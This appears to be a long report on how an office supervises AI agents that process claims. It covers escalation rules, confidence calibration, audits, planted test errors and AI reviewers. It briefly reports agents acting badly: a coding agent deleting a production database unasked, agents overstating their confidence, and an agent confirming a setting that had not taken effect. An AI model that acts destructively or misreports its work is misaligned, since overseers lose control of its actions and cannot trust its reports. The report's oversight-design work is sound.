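When caseworkers share claims, two of them will sometimes give opposite answers on the same claim. For example, one caseworker might propose paying a general claim for a damp wall, and the district's owner might then see the address and blame the drain. As with conflicting instructions, a person has to settle the disagreement, so the office needs to name who decides each kind of question.

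For facts about a district, that should normally be its owner. A vote would be a mistake, because she knows about the drain and three caseworkers who have never heard of it could outvote her. She should still give her reason, so that her colleagues can record the drain and avoid repeating the argument.

Questions about what the rules mean should go to one person for the whole office, perhaps a manager or the caseworker who knows the regulations best. Whether a shed counts as part of a home, for example, should not depend on which district it is in.

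Refusals are harder, because an owner who has known a family for a long time may hold a grudge against them. If she wants to refuse a claim that a colleague would pay, a third person who knows neither the family nor the colleague's reasons could read the evidence and decide. In an office of four, this may mean asking a manager or a neighbouring office. Until then, the agents should do whatever the office can most easily reverse. They could hold the disputed payment for the wall, pay the undisputed living grant, and tell the family that the claim is still open.

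## Deciding when an agent must stop and ask

The four caseworkers can check 84 of the 400 claims their agents prepare each day. Those checks are most useful if they include the claims the agents got wrong, so the office has to decide when an agent should escalate a claim to a caseworker.

### The basic rule

Suppose an agent has reached a decision on a claim. Let p be the chance that the decision is wrong, and C the cost of an error that nobody catches. If the agent goes ahead, the expected cost is p × C.

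If the agent asks, the office pays c for the caseworker's time. She catches an error with probability s, so an error still gets past her with probability p × (1 − s), and the expected cost is c + p × (1 − s) × C. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

p × s × C > c.

If a check takes 12 minutes and a caseworker costs $50 an hour, c is $10. Suppose an error costs $400 on average, including the work of reopening the claim, and the caseworker catches 70% of errors. The agent should then ask when p is above 10 / (0.7 × 400), or about 3.6%, so an agent that is 95% likely to be right should still ask. If an error cost only $50, the threshold would be about 29%.

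DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a similar rule but assume that the person's answer is always right. With the same costs, their threshold would be 2.5%, and the office would pay for some checks that aren't worth it. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) models a junior agent that can hand its job to a senior one, and allows for the senior's mistakes. It also counts the cost of the remaining steps. Handing over early saves that cost, so the junior should ask more readily early in a long job than late in it.

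A caseworker can also change a correct decision to a wrong one, as the reviewing physicians sometimes did with AMIE's diagnoses. If she did this to 1% of correct decisions, the threshold would rise from 3.6% to 4.9%.

### Why the threshold rises when caseworkers are busy

The $10 covers only the caseworker's time. An extra claim also delays the claims behind it, and the total delay grows as she gets busier. According to the queueing formula for a single specialist, one more claim adds about two hours of total waiting, including its own, if she is busy 70% of the time, and nearly 20 hours if she is busy 90% of the time. If an hour of waiting costs a family $1, then c is about $12 in the first case and $30 in the second, and the threshold rises from 4.3% to 10.6%.

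A fixed threshold therefore sends caseworkers too many claims on busy days and too few on quiet ones. Some companies already adjust for this. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) mentions that OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company, can change its customer-service agents' escalation thresholds when staffing is tight.

A simple way to adjust is to rank the waiting claims by how much each minute of checking would save, which is p × s × C divided by the length of the check. With s at 0.7, three claims might compare like this:

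| Claim | Chance of error | Cost of error | Length of check | Saving per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear date on an invoice | 10% | $400 | 4 minutes | $7.00 |
| Large repair where the records conflict | 5% | $4,000 | 30 minutes | $4.67 |
| Missing receipt for a heater | 50% | $60 | 12 minutes | $1.75 |

The heater claim is the most likely to be wrong but should come last.

This ranking is an approximation because it scores each claim separately. Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking of this kind is always best when several agents share one person, because the right order depends on what else is waiting. In their model, each agent lacks one piece of information. It can search the records for it, ask the person, or work on parts of the job that don't need it. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, because the answer can arrive while it works. If it finds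 the information first, it withdraws the question.

An agent should decide when to stop searching based on the chance that another search will succeed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a missing lease is in the office's records, and each search finds it 60% of the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. That falls to 17% after one failure and 8% after two, so the agent should soon stop and ask.

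One method for coordinating agents' questions to a person had average costs 18% to 31% lower than three common rules for when to ask, across 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks each. But the model assumes that the person's answers are always correct and that each agent can identify what information it is missing. The second assumption is often false in practice.

### Asking agents how sure they are

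The rule requires an estimate of p, but an agent asked to supply it may be overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks and then estimate how likely each of their solutions was to be right. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its solutions a 73% chance on average, but only 35% were right. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% when 22% were right, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% when 27% were right.

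An office could correct for plain overconfidence. If the claims an agent rates as 95% safe are right 85% of the time, the office can read 95% as 85%. This correction doesn't help if the agent is poor at ranking claims by how safe they are, and ranking matters most to an office that can check only some of its claims. Given one successful solution and one failure, the three models rated the success higher between 51% and 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate raised this to 57% for Gemini and 64% for Claude but didn't help GPT. With 100 tasks, these changes could be due to chance.

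Models also differ in how accurate a prediction must be before they act on it without asking. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, along with a figure for how accurate a prediction was likely to be. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when that figure was 53%, while GPT-5-nano escalated half the time when it was 91%. Two models would apparently have escalated more than half of the decisions they were certain to get right. Switching models could therefore double or halve an office's escalations even if the claims stayed the same.

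Telling an agent how much worse an error is than asking helps it decide when to ask. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that an error was four times as bad as asking, and let it reason for longer, its escalation decisions were right 87% of the time, up from 65%. They also trained a small model to do the calculation explicitly. It was almost always right when it had the accuracy figure, but only about 84% of the time without it. The office should therefore measure how often agents are wrong on each kind of claim and give them that figure, rather than rely on the agents' own impressions.

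These models are no longer the newest, and later ones may be better at judging their own accuracy. An office can check this by comparing its agents' stated confidence with their results on old claims.

#### Two systems with the same accuracy

A better confidence signal can save a lot of human work. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave an answer and stated its confidence. Answers below a confidence threshold would go to a clinician, and the rest would be accepted.

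The researchers used half the cases to choose a threshold for each system and the other half to test it. A system qualified only if they could be 95% confident that it and its reviewers together were right at least 76% of the time. Without help, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To qualify, GPT-5.4 needed clinicians to review 39.2% of cases, and Sonnet 5 needed them to review 29.6%.

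Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence better predicted which answers were wrong. The published figures imply that about 84% of the answers it did not send for review were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. With 400 claims a day, Sonnet 5 would need 118 checks and GPT-5.4 would need 157. At 12 minutes per check, the flood-relief office could not finish either number in its 1,008 minutes.

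No clinician reviewed these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. GPT-5.4 would still have qualified if reviewers were right 81% of the time, and Sonnet 5 if they were right 68% of the time, so the result doesn't depend heavily on that assumption. The exact percentages are less certain. Both systems overshot the target, with estimated reliabilities of 82.8% and 85.6%, partly because a system that uses only a few confidence levels allows only a few thresholds. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five levels and qualified only by sending every case to review. Qwen-3.7-Plus had a better signal than the equally accurate MiniMax-M3 but needed almost twice as much review, because its nearest usable threshold was much stricter than necessary.

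A target of 76% is also low for decisions about people's homes. At a target of 85%, every system needed reviewers for more than 90% of cases.

### Disagreement between agents

Another approach is to give the same claim to several agents and ask a caseworker when their answers differ. This catches some errors that a single agent's confidence would miss, but agents often agree on a wrong answer. In the programming experiment, on 87% of tasks all three models made the same prediction about whether an attempt would succeed, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When told to look for problems, the models agreed on 44% of tasks and were right in 38% of those cases. Agents told to find problems are therefore more useful as a second opinion than agents that repeat the job.

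*LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) tested whether disagreement among a model's answers can warn that information is missing. It sampled the model's answers repeatedly, with and without the background text that a question depended on. In 175 of 400 cases, the model answered correctly with the text and gave varying answers without it, so disagreement would have given a warning. In 41 cases, it gave the same wrong answer nearly every time without the text. Copies of an agent that don't know about the drain could likewise all wrongly blame the flood.

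Someone also has to act on a warning. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the study of failed runs described earlier, found that in 31% of runs an agent, tool or check flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. An office should therefore have software stop the claim when agents disagree, rather than let the agents decide what to do.

### Statistical guarantees

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use past cases to limit how often a system misses the right answer. A simple version for the relief office would work like this:

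1. Take 199 old claims with known correct decisions. For each, have the agent score how poorly the correct decision seemed to fit the evidence.
2. Sort the scores and take the 190th smallest as the limit.
3. For a new claim, keep every possible decision (pay in full, pay in part, refuse) whose score is no higher than the limit.
4. If exactly one decision remains, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise it asks.

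The decisions the agent keeps will include the correct one at least 95% of the time, however bad the agent is at judging itself. A poor agent will keep more decisions and ask more often.

The guarantee covers all claims together, but the office cares about the claims that agents settle alone. If the guarantee permits 20 misses in 400 claims and agents settle half of the claims alone, all 20 misses could fall among those 200, for an error rate of 10%. The misses could also all be on one street. The guarantee holds only if new claims resemble the old ones, which they may not after a flood in a different part of town.

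Chatrath and colleagues fix a threshold and then test it on fresh cases, a procedure that is easier to explain to a manager. Their results also show why the office should leave a margin. When they aimed five percentage points above the target on the first half of the cases, 95% of the thresholds passed the test on the second half, compared with 46% without the margin.

### Fixed rules for irreversible acts

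Fixed rules don't depend on anyone's estimate of p. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines them with a confidence threshold: an agent should ask if its chance of success is below the threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. In the relief office, an agent would always ask before refusing a claim or paying more than the normal limit, and the payment software can enforce this.

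The basic rule supports a fixed requirement to ask before acts with a very large C. If a mistake would cost $40,000, asking is worthwhile even when the chance of error is one in 2,000. But a fixed requirement covers only acts that somebody thought of in advance, and one that is too broad wastes time. A requirement to ask before sending any letter would produce hundreds of questions a day about harmless acknowledgements.

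### How well agents recognise gaps

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents know when to ask. They removed or made vague three to five necessary pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agents could ask questions of an AI model acting as a colleague, which supplied a missing piece only when a question targeted it.

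The four models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when they were given all the information, but only 5% to 39% when they had to ask for missing information. None solved more than about a tenth of the programming tasks when they had to ask. The best model asked about roughly 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, and no model asked about more than 36% of the gaps in the programming tasks. Only 26% to 57% of the questions targeted a real gap.

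Trinh and colleagues chose information gaps that an agent couldn't fill by searching or guessing, so agents would fail less often in ordinary work. They tested models from early 2026. Training a smaller model on this kind of task improved both its questions and its results, which suggests that newer models could do considerably better.

An agent asked to list all its questions before it starts will miss most of them. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the database gaps while working on the tasks, but only 11% when it had just the written request and couldn't look at the database. A claims agent, for example, may have no reason to ask who lives at an address until it has opened the second claim from there.

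Usage data suggest that agents ask mostly about uncertainties they recognize. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article in The Decoder on Anthropic's usage data, reports that Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of cases, it asked the user to choose between approaches. When users interrupted the agent, their most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction that the agent had not asked for.

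### Facts an agent doesn't know exist

An agent that lacks a local fact may be confident because nothing suggests to it that the fact exists. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) describes this as confidence within an impoverished picture of what matters. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAXIS*, give the example of an agent that had to write code to set up a search system. Its code ran without errors but failed every test, because the project had two unwritten conventions. One required the code to register its language model in a shared list, or other parts of the project would silently use a different model. The agent's reasoning record showed no sign that it had noticed anything missing.

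Better-calibrated confidence wouldn't solve this. Suppose 1,000 claims look alike to the agents. For 20 of them, from the street with the bad drain, the agents' decision has a 50% chance of being wrong, and for the other 980 the chance is 1%. The agents would make about 20 errors, so a perfectly calibrated agent would put the chance of error at 2% for every claim. That is below the 3.6% threshold, so the agent would ask about none of them.

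A caseworker can separate the 20 claims from the rest by listing the street as a warning sign. Checking them costs $200 and saves an expected 20 × 0.5 × 0.7 × $400 = $2,800. Caseworkers drew up lists of streets, builders and kinds of damage to sort claims, and they can use those lists here too.

Software should compare each claim with the lists and stop any that match, however confident the agent is. Storing the sign where an agent could look it up is not enough. In *Keep It InMind* (2026), most memory systems could recall a stored fact almost perfectly when asked for it. When a question made the fact relevant without mentioning it, the fact reached the model in at most 12% of runs. One system recalled a nut allergy on request and then recommended macarons, which contain almonds. PRAXIS avoids this problem by attaching knowledge to parts of the code and showing it whenever an agent opens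 those parts. Its agents solved about 17% more tasks than agents using the best alternative method. Jiang and colleagues tested this method for supplying knowledge, not for deciding when to ask, but a warning list needs the same kind of automatic prompt.

The office can judge each warning sign by the basic rule. If "any damp wall" stops 200 claims and the caseworkers find that the agents were wrong in two of them, the error rate is 1% and the sign isn't worth keeping at $10 a check. A sign that has stopped only ten claims, none of them with errors, may still be a good one.

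The lists contain only what caseworkers already suspect. If a second drain has started to leak and nobody has noticed, neither the agents nor the lists will stop the claims from it, so the office also needs random audits.

### Approval fatigue

If agents ask too often, people stop reading the questions. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue. They point out that a person who approves an agent's actions has to keep track of its plan, what it has already done and what might go wrong, often while doing her own work.

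Software developers have the most experience with deciding when an agent must stop and ask. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent inside the company. Under manual approval, 720 of them would have interrupted the user, many for mundane things such as a network request. Some users responded to such interruptions by approving whole categories in advance, including every command that began with "python", which lets an agent run almost anything.

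Users of Claude Code approved 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requested actions were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they were willing to object when a question gave them something to think about.

Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to support its August 2026 decision to replace user approval with an automated check by default on most plans. The testers also had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. Even so, the decline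 within sessions is a warning for any office that relies on approvals.

In the basic rule, fatigue lowers s, the share of errors the caseworker catches. If she caught 17% of errors instead of 70%, asking her would be worthwhile only when the chance of error was above 15%. If she caught 5%, the chance of error would have to be above 50%. Sending more claims to a tired caseworker can therefore make each check less useful. Her attention would probably fall more slowly than the testers' did, because a 12-minute check of a claim gives her more time to think than a yes-or-no prompt.

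The office can reduce fatigue by making agents ask fewer, more complete questions. An agent could present its proposed decision once, instead of requesting permission to open a file, then to contact a builder, then to change a figure. It should state why it stopped, what evidence there is against its proposal and what answer it needs. "Is 16 River Road a separate household? The names differ but the bank account is the same" is easier to answer well than "Approve payment?"

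### The relief office's escalation budget

Suppose the office allows 48 escalations a day, or 12% of claims. At 12 minutes each, they take 576 of the 1,008 minutes that the caseworkers have for checking. The other 432 minutes are enough for 36 audits, which cover about a tenth of the 352 claims that agents settle alone. An ordinary day might look like this:

| Reason for the check | Claims | Minutes |
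|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, such as refusals and large payments | 20 | 240 |
| Caseworkers' warning signs | 16 | 192 |
| Highest expected saving among the rest | 12 | 144 |
| Random audits | 36 | 432 |
| Total | 84 | 1,008 |

Each caseworker then answers 12 escalations a day, far fewer than the 50 requests after which Anthropic's testers had almost stopped refusing dangerous commands.

On a bad day, the agents may try to escalate 80 claims, 30 of them because of fixed rules and 20 because of warning signs. Checking them all would take 960 minutes and leave time for only four audits. The office needs audits to find errors that its triggers miss, but they are tempting to drop because no family is waiting for one. If the office reserves time for 20 audits, it can check 64 escalations. The caseworkers would take the 50 claims escalated because of rules or warning signs, and the 14 others with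 the highest expected saving per minute.

That leaves 16 claims without an answer. If the office can easily reverse the decision, the agents can go ahead and mark the claim for a caseworker to revisit. Otherwise, the claim should wait until the next day. An agent should never treat silence as approval, especially when everyone is too busy to reply.

The office can also tell whether it has enough caseworkers by looking at the claims that just miss being checked. Suppose that, on ordinary days, the unchecked claim most worth checking has a 10% chance of being wrong. Checking it would cost $10 and save an expected $28. If there are always several such claims, another hour of a caseworker's time would cost $50 and save about $140.

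## Checking finished work

The flood-relief office has time for 36 random audits a day, but an audit helps only if the caseworker would notice a mistake. Experiments with people who check agents' work suggest that she often wouldn't, even when she works hard and feels sure of the result. It matters what information she looks for and where she gets it.

### A review procedure

Suppose an agent has approved $2,300 for a damp kitchen wall, with a tidy explanation and six photographs. A caseworker who starts with the explanation will probably find that each step follows from the one before. She could work in this order instead:

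1. **Decide what would show that the decision is wrong.** If the flood soaked the wall, the house next door should have a water mark at about the same height. If it has none, or if the wall was already damp last winter, the agent is probably wrong.
2. **Get that evidence independently of the agent's account.** She opens the neighbour's file and last year's photographs herself, or telephones the neighbour. The agent's summary of the neighbour's file doesn't count, and neither does its answer to "Are you sure?"
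3. **Judge.** She now reads the agent's explanation and compares it with what she found. If she couldn't get the evidence, she records the claim as unchecked rather than correct.

In 12 minutes she can look for one or two such pieces of evidence, so she should check for mistakes that are both plausible and serious. Her local knowledge is most useful in the first step, because someone who has never heard of the drain has no reason to ask about last winter. The procedure can still fail if the agent is wrong for a reason she didn't think of.

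### Why activity is not enough

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills six short tasks and an agent that wrote the code. Each person received two correct programs, two with a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and two with a silent defect that the checks missed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent.

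They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. They did not miss the rest through idleness:

| What participants did | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check. The most common failure came early. In 23 cases, people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its code without first deciding what might be wrong with it. One program had to add up members' charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the example would not necessarily reveal this error, and testing a cancelled charge would not reveal it. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total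 should be zero.

People's confidence ratings were almost useless for spotting missed defects. The share of defects that people fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, while average confidence on each task stayed between 3.8 and 4.5 out of 5. When people missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 79% of cases. An office therefore can't find its weak audits by asking caseworkers how sure they are.

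Counting their clicks wouldn't work either. People who fixed the defect spent longer on the task than those who didn't (10.8 minutes versus 5.8), but they also spent a larger share of that time not typing (62% versus 43%). Some of the extra time probably went on the repair, and the rest may have been spent reading and thinking, which look like inactivity in a log.

Knowledge of the subject seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants also fixed more of the defects in the second half (51%) than in the first (28%), after seeing how their first three programs had done. They didn't check more often in the second half, but in more of their checks they produced the evidence that mattered and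 interpreted it correctly.

A visible failure may also make people more attentive for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence at most.

Caseworkers might do better than the study's participants because real families depend on them, whereas one participant admitted that the tasks felt low-stakes. But two-thirds of the programs in the study had a defect, and someone who audits claims that are nearly all correct has less reason to stay suspicious than the participants did.

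### What a record of the agent's steps can do

Many agents record their plan, their actions and what they saw. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such records help people find errors. It reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using a Microsoft agent that carries out tasks in a web browser.

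In the first study, participants had the full record, including screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of those, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Participants found the record long and repetitive.

The second study tried three shorter displays of finished tasks. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a short text with links to screenshots. The third listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family wanted no guest passes.

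| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. But participants' explanations suggest that the display also mattered, since people who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows the plan clearly but hides how well the agent carried out each step.

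In the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary record. They were right in 37 of 48 cases with the new display and 35 of 48 without it. The published averages imply that they recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the small gain came from no longer rejecting correct answers. With the new display, they recognised errors about 40 seconds sooner, but when they missed one, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary record.

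The study had so few participants that it could have missed a real improvement. Or the display might not help, because reviewers still relied on the agent's account, which the display made look more official. The researchers prepared the display by hand from the agent's own record, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick.

People also find it hard to tell from a record whether an agent checked its own work. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), annotators who judged this agreed only slightly more than they would by chance (0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An automatic detector mistook an agent stuck in a loop for one verifying its result.

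A caseworker at the relief office could still start a review by choosing what to check from a list of the agent's assumptions, such as "the wall was dry before the flood." The list should also include what the agent looked for and didn't find; participants wanted to see this. Each line should link to the original document, and the caseworker should treat a tick as the agent's opinion.

### One scientist and a team of agents

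A reviewer is better able to check work when she can see results without relying on the agents' explanations. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. One scientist directed a team of agents through three sessions, totalling more than 50 hours, that used X-rays to map films made of tiny particles. A lead agent divided the work among four others, which operated the instrument, analysed the images, chose where to measure next and drew live maps.

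Afterwards, an AI system went through every message and traced 392 corrections. Where it could, it identified who introduced each error, who caught it and who fixed it.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| Introduced by the lead agent | 61% | 45% | 45% |
| Introduced by the other four agents | 28% | 40% | 40% |
| Introduced by the scientist | 6% | 6% | 5% |
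| Scientist's share of catches, lead agent's errors | 23% | 5% | 17% |
| Scientist's share of catches, other agents' errors | 12% | 12% | 26% |
| Scientist's share of catches, all agents' errors | 19% | 9% | 21% |

The agents caught the remaining errors, often their own. They also caught 19 of the scientist's 21 errors, including a wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten. The agents did nearly all the repairs, and Luthra and colleagues credit the scientist with only one fix, to the program that connected the agents to the instrument.

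The scientist caught few problems, but they were different in kind from those the agents caught. Agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, whereas the scientist often noticed that a result made no physical sense, usually by looking at a map. Once, the measurements had drifted towards areas where the particles were packed in the wrong pattern for the question being studied. Another time, the analysis reported particle directions at points where the data contained no valid signal.

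In the clearest example, the team had set the smallest distance between two measurements to 0.01 millimetres, and the lead agent correctly confirmed the setting. But the scientist saw on the map that the points still lay on a grid 0.05 millimetres apart. The agent that chose the points then found the fault in its code that had stopped the setting from taking effect. Similarly, an agent in the relief office might confirm that it had put a payment on hold while the bank statement showed that the money had gone.

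#### What one deployment can show

The 12% figure is not the scientist's catch rate, because the record contains only errors that somebody caught. If the scientist and the agents had all overlooked a hundred other errors, the percentages would be the same. The record also can't show what would have happened without the scientist. The agents might have noticed the drifting measurements an hour later or not at all.

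All three sessions involved one scientist, one instrument and one software platform, and their differences have several possible causes. In the second session, the lead agent could hold much less text in its working memory, and the other agents corrected many of its statements, which may be why the scientist's share was lower. The tracing is also imperfect. A human annotator agreed with 18 of 21 sampled corrections, and two models from another company confirmed 84% and 79% of all the corrections.

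The case is good evidence that a person can find errors a capable team of agents has let through, and it describes some of them, but it is weak evidence of how common they are. An office could keep the same kind of log, noting who made each error, who caught it and what gave it away. After a few months it would have a list of mistakes that only caseworkers find, and could turn some of them into warning signs.

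### What random audits can establish

To estimate the errors that nobody has caught, the office needs a random sample. Suppose caseworkers audit 36 claims a day for 20 working days and find no errors in the 720. The agents may still make some. If a share p of their decisions is wrong, the chance that 720 random claims contain no error at all is

(1 − p)⁷²⁰.

The chance of the audits finding no errors falls to 5% when the error rate, p, is about 0.42%. A higher rate would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time, so the office can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.42%. Dividing three by the number of audits gives almost the same limit.

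The calculation assumes that caseworkers notice every error in the claims they audit. If they catch 70%, an audit reveals an error with probability 0.7p, and the limit rises to 0.42% / 0.7, or about 0.6%. Agents settle 352 claims a day on their own, or 7,040 in 20 days, so an error rate of 0.6% would mean about 42 wrong decisions in that time. If caseworkers caught only 39% of errors, as the programmers did, the limit would be 1.1%.

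The office will usually find something, and then the limit is higher:

| Errors found in 720 audits | Limit if reviewers catch every error | Limit if reviewers catch 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42% | 0.59% |
| 1 | 0.66% | 0.94% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 2.1% |

A manager should be a little suspicious if a month of audits finds no errors. If agents got 5% of these claims wrong and caseworkers caught 70% of the errors, the caseworkers would find about 25 errors in 720 audits. Finding none could mean that the agents are excellent or that the caseworkers have stopped looking.

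The limits hold only if software draws the claims at random. If caseworkers choose them, or skip the thick files, the sample no longer represents the rest. The limits also describe an average over the whole office and period. Each district gets about 180 of the 720 audits, and even if all 180 are clean, the upper limit on that district's error rate is about 1.65%. After a change of model or an important new instruction, the count should start again, because the earlier audits checked agents that worked differently.

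### Looking for rare, severe errors

A low average can hide a few terrible mistakes. Suppose the agents overlook a letter saying that someone in the house depends on an oxygen machine, and settle the claim without marking it urgent. If this happens in one claim in 2,000, it would happen three or four times in 20 days. If caseworkers catch 70% of the errors in the claims they audit, the 720 random audits have a 22% chance of revealing at least one case. For a 95% chance, the office would need almost 8,600 audits, which would take 238 working days.

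A targeted check is far more efficient than random auditing. Software could list every settled claim that mentions medical equipment. If these make up 2% of the total, there are about seven a day, and checking them all takes 84 minutes. Over 20 days, caseworkers would on average find two or three of the three or four errors, compared with 0.25 from all 720 random audits.

If the targeted checks replaced seven of the 36 random audits each day, the limit after a clean month would rise only slightly, from 0.42% to 0.52%. The office shouldn't drop random audits altogether, because a search for "oxygen" will miss a handwritten note about "Dad's breathing machine". It should also keep the two sets of results separate, because targeted claims aren't a random sample and including them would distort the estimated error rate.

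Even the best audit finds some errors too late to fix them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 documented failures between people and AI agents, including some actions that nobody could undo. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a founder's production database, and he learned of it afterwards. The relief office can reduce this problem by auditing claims, where possible, before their payments and letters go out.

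### Planted test cases

The 70% catch rate has so far been an assumption, but the office can measure its caseworkers' actual rate by planting errors. It takes a claim that several people agree is correct, changes one thing, and puts it among the day's audits without saying which one it is. It might attach a photograph of a different house or double the price of a boiler. Software has to block the altered claim so that no payment or letter can go out. Caseworkers should know that the office does this, but not when.

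Suppose the office replaces two real audits a day with planted claims that contain errors. A month in which the real audits find no errors would then put the upper limit on the agents' error rate at 0.44% instead of 0.42%, before allowing for errors the caseworkers miss. If caseworkers catch 28 of the 40 planted errors, their catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 53% and 83%. At 53%, the limit on the agents' error rate would be about 0.8%. Each caseworker would see only ten planted claims, too few to compare caseworkers fairly.

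*EduPanel* (2026) used planted errors to test experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. A single catch rate can therefore mislead an office that plants only large errors into overestimating its caseworkers, so the office should record results for small and large errors separately, along with false alarms.

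Experts who disagreed with a planted error also rarely changed their own rating. So the office should check whether a caseworker who noticed the error changed the decision, since noticing it doesn't help the family otherwise.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that human raters found 34% of a sample of contradictions planted in research papers to fit badly with the neighbouring sentences. Even with such clues, AI reviewers did poorly, and they did worse on real mistakes. The best source of test cases is the office's own file of errors that agents made and somebody later discovered, with the names and dates changed. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a study in which reviewers checked a paper written by an agent. The researchers had an AI sort planted errors into easy, medium and hard, then removed those that were almost impossible to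 find in the time available. A relief office could sort its test cases the same way to make sure they aren't all easy.

Some of the planted errors should be omissions. A caseworker may quickly notice a wrong price but not a missing letter from the landlord.

### What AI reviewers catch

A second AI can check every claim, which caseworkers can't. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI systems from several companies. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, far more than any one system caught alone. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measurements.

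Litvak didn't measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers. Many of its comments on other matters may have been right, since the original papers had flaws of their own. At that rate, the relief office would get about 51 comments per claim, which would be too many to use even if most were correct. The office would have to limit the AI reviewer to problems that could change a decision, and measure how often caseworkers agreed with it.

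A second review seems to catch more errors when a different model does it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of code and writing by one model, with 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than from combining different models.

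The reviewer's ability matters if the reviewer is allowed to change the work. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review each other's solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer could rewrite a program but couldn't run it.

| Writer | Alone | After review by Claude | After review by GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
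| GPT | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

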